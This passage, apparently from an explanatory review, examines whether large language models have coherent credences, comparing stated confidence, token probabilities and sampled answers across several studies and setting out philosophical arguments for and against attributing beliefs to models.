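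Stated confidence appeared far more coherent, with violations in only 4.9% of the two-step cases. It also came closer to obeying the product rule, by which confidence in the full answer equals confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first. The average deviation was 0.06 for stated confidence and 0.26 for the samples. However, the model stated a confidence close to 100% almost every time, and a model that always stated 100% would pass these tests even if its confidence had nothing to do with the questions.

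The same habit causes large errors when confidence is added up across rival answers. At most one of them can be right, so the total should be 1. For stated confidence, the total differed from 1 by 5.1 on average, about as much as if the model gave six different answers nearly 100% each. Sample shares pass this test automatically because they are fractions of one set of samples.

### Incoherent beliefs or a faulty measure

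Any violation means either that the model's credences are incoherent or that they are coherent but measured inaccurately. In either case, as Matta and colleagues say, a user can't rely on the numbers to make decisions. But only the first explanation counts against the model having coherent beliefs.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured Qwen3.8-27B in two ways and got opposite errors. They used 160 items with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In many, the task was to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They asked the model whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. They recorded the probability of the token "yes" and also asked the model to state a probability.

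| Result over 480 pairs of questions | Token probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average total for "it is X" and "it is not X" | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Pairs in which the model rejected both | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs in which the model accepted both | 4 | 47 |

The two measures can't both accurately reflect one set of credences. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the measurement method rather than from the model's underlying judgement.

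They also show where coherence and calibration overlap. Exactly one of the three labels is right, so the average probability for a single label should be 1/3. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave an average of 0.38. Its three probabilities therefore add up to an average of 1.14 instead of 1, so they are incoherent and, on average, overconfident. The researchers could detect the overconfidence without knowing which label was right for any item.

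Matta and colleagues propose a way to tell the two explanations apart. If a measure stays the same when the question is reworded but still violates the logical rules, the problem is probably in the beliefs. Their results don't yet allow this diagnosis. Rewording changed the sample shares by 0.16 on average, and the stated numbers hardly moved because nearly all of them were at the maximum.

### Whether human incoherence matters

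People's probability judgements are incoherent too, yet we still say that people have beliefs. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to estimate the probabilities of pairs of future events, such as a rainy day and a cold day, and of their combinations. The models' estimates broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do. Larger models came closer to following the rules, but none followed them fully.

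Two leading theories of human judgement explain this pattern without assuming incoherent beliefs. Both suppose that a person has a coherent underlying probability, θ, and estimates it from a few mental samples. In one theory, random noise corrupts the samples. In the other, the person combines N samples with a prior of strength β that pulls the estimate towards 50%, so the average report is:

report = (N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

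With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. If two events that can't both happen have underlying probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the probability that one or the other happens is 0.9. On average, the person would report 0.58, 0.34 and 0.82, but the first two add up to 0.92. A bettor could profit from these reports even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. For an event and its opposite, the distortions cancel, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.58 and 0.42, which still add up to 1.

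Incoherent reports are therefore weak evidence that a model has no beliefs. The phone-battery effect also has a human counterpart. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that irrelevant numbers influence people's estimates.

But resembling people in this way is not evidence of belief either. Models learn from human text, so they may have picked up the numbers people tend to give, along with their errors. People give plenty of other evidence of belief, because they plan and act on what they think. The amount of incoherence also matters. A small distortion of a coherent set of credences could explain GPT-OSS-120B's results on single shares, but that explanation is much less plausible for a model that does nearly as badly as one that always answers 50%.

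### Whether current methods can detect credences

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers mean when they say that a model is 75% confident, and whether they are entitled to say it. They defend three claims:

- Researchers generally mean it literally.
- Models may well have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- Even if models have credences, current methods may not track them.

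The way researchers use the word "confidence" supports the first claim. They describe models as confident in claims about the world, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and not only in claims about which token comes next. Many also say that they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, not just to produce useful numbers, and that goal makes sense only if models have uncertainty to report. Some researchers surely do use "confidence" as shorthand for a token probability, as Keeling and Street accept.

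For the second claim, they take a credence to be a mental state that helps to cause behaviour, as it does in people. The best argument that models have credences is that such states would explain abilities such as finding a route through a simulated environment. But learned patterns in text might explain the same abilities. Information about truth in a model's activations doesn't establish that the model has credences either, because it could belong to a state other than belief.

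Keeling and Street argue for the third claim by examining the methods one at a time. They object that a model's stated confidence is randomly sampled, so the model could have written a different number. This objection is not very strong, since a noisy measurement can still be informative. Their more serious worry is that models learn to produce humanlike text through processes unlike those behind human speech, so a model might write "I'm 75% sure" for reasons unrelated to any credence.

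The spread of sampled answers depends on settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature, while a credence should belong to the model. Keeling and Street allow that sampling from the unaltered distribution avoids this problem. We still lack a reason to expect credences to show up as frequencies. Nakkiran and colleagues use the training loss to explain why frequencies match accuracy in base models, without referring to credences, and a sceptic could regard this explanation as complete.

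Token probabilities need a rule that converts them into credences. Suppose someone asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, its synonyms 0.10, "No" and its synonyms 0.15, "Probably" 0.12 and unrelated words 0.03. Keeling and Street consider three rules, and reject each of them:

| Rule | Credence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Use the probability of "Yes" | 0.60 | It ignores other words for yes |
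| Add the synonyms of "Yes" | 0.70 | Credences in the claim and its denial add up to only 0.85 |
| Divide that sum by the total for yes and no | 0.82 | It ignores "Probably", which also expresses a view |

A better rule would have to combine a 0.70 probability of saying yes with a 0.12 probability of saying "Probably", and they see no obvious way to do this. The rule would also have to handle probabilities that change with the wording of the question.

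Some of these objections matter less in practice. In Li and colleagues' test, the median total probability for the yes and no tokens was 0.97, which leaves little for other answers such as "Probably". Keeling and Street also require a rule that gives the exact credence, but a researcher might accept a rough estimate. Sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss, because there is no reason to treat one of several equivalent questions as the right one.

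### Conditions for belief

Some philosophers have tried to say what it would take for a model to have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, start from the problem that one can't pay a model. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets or by paying them according to a proper scoring rule, and it isn't clear that a model would care about the money. They therefore look for beliefs inside the network and propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like:

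- Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence requires it to respect logic and probability, including for combined claims such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and to survive rewording.
- Uniformity requires the same way of reading the state to work across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output, so that changing a true belief to a false one would generally make its performance worse.

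A state can meet each condition more or less fully. Herrmann and Levinstein think that people are coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful, and that the same standard should apply to models. A state has to meet the conditions together because each is too easy to meet alone. For example, a state could represent "most Westerners believe this" rather than "this is true" and still be accurate on well-known facts and fairly coherent.

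Uniformity is the most debatable condition. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. They admit that a model could track the truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense, without a single state that represents them.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs predicts its actions well enough, whatever its internal state. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether this works for nine models, using 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

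For each case, they put 16 separate questions to the model about the same unknown fact. One asked for a probability, two for a rating on a scale, and 13 for a yes-or-no decision. They then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1 that could account for all the answers. For a decision, they assumed:

log-odds of saying yes = a + b × log-odds of z

Here b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. A flexible enough formula could describe almost any behaviour with one number, so it matters that this one is simple. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

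For the most capable models, the predictions ranked a pair of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions were much worse for weaker models. In the best models, the stated probability alone accounted for over 90% of the improvement over chance. This answers part of Keeling and Street's worry, because a stated probability that predicts 15 other responses is unlikely to be just a figure of speech.

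Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in different ways. They told the model to say yes if the probability was above one third, told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that would win two points or lose one. All three imply a threshold of one third. The strongest models switched from no to yes near the threshold they were given under every description. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before saying yes when the decision was described as a bet.

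These results are compatible with the Dutch books because all 16 questions about a case concern the same event. A model could answer them consistently and still give a union of two events the wrong probability. Smolin and Wilder show that a single number can account for a capable model's decisions about one event, which is an important part, but not all, of what credences do.

Credences should also respond properly to evidence. Filbry and colleagues tested this with a version of Twenty Questions, comparing a model's final probabilities for each animal with those implied by its own judgements of the individual answers. Without reasoning, the models soon violated the rules of probability, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In a second test, about invented proteins, the prompt supplied all the probabilities, and reasoning models came close to the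 exact result. This test is less relevant to belief because the models only had to do the calculation.

If models do have credences, it is not obvious whether these belong to the trained model or to a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times and asked them for several probabilities after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them, so the credences seem to belong partly to the model and partly to the conversation.

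### The case against belief

Sceptics can accept nearly all of these findings. The best-known sceptical view is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which reproduce statistical patterns from their training text without understanding it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on this view, one sign of the lack of understanding is that a model may agree with contradictory premises in different conversations. The Dutch books across separate conversations are a precise version of that complaint.

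The fact that a language model was trained to predict text doesn't show that it lacks beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that concluding that it does confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but keeping track of the truth helped them reproduce. It could also help a model predict text.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses two better arguments. One is that apparently intelligent behaviour breaks down when circumstances change slightly. The other offers a different causal explanation of the behaviour, which removes the reason to attribute it to a mind. Either argument can succeed by showing that the evidence for beliefs is weaker than it looks, without proving that models lack beliefs.

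The argument from robustness is strong for models whose probabilities change when someone mentions an irrelevant detail, such as coffee. It is weaker for the best models in Smolin and Wilder's tests, whose decisions remained predictable when both the subject and the description of the choice changed. The argument also needs a standard that people could meet, since irrelevant details easily sway them too.

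The argument from causes is harder to answer. A model trained on human writing has seen many people state a probability and then act on it, so its decisions could be consistent because it writes as such a person would. Predicting the model's decisions more accurately can't alone rule this out, because a perfect imitation of a consistent forecaster would be just as predictable. An interpretationist would reply that a perfect imitation has the beliefs. Someone who thinks a credence must be a particular kind of internal state would want to see how the model produces the imitation.

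*Deflating Deflationism* proposes a moderate position that accepts some attributions of mental states to models, as long as they don't depend on strong metaphysical assumptions. On this approach, a credence could be whatever state guides a model's forecasts and decisions roughly as human credences guide ours. A model could have credences in this sense without being conscious. The strongest current models are plausible candidates when they judge a single event, but the case is much weaker when they judge logically connected events in separate conversations.
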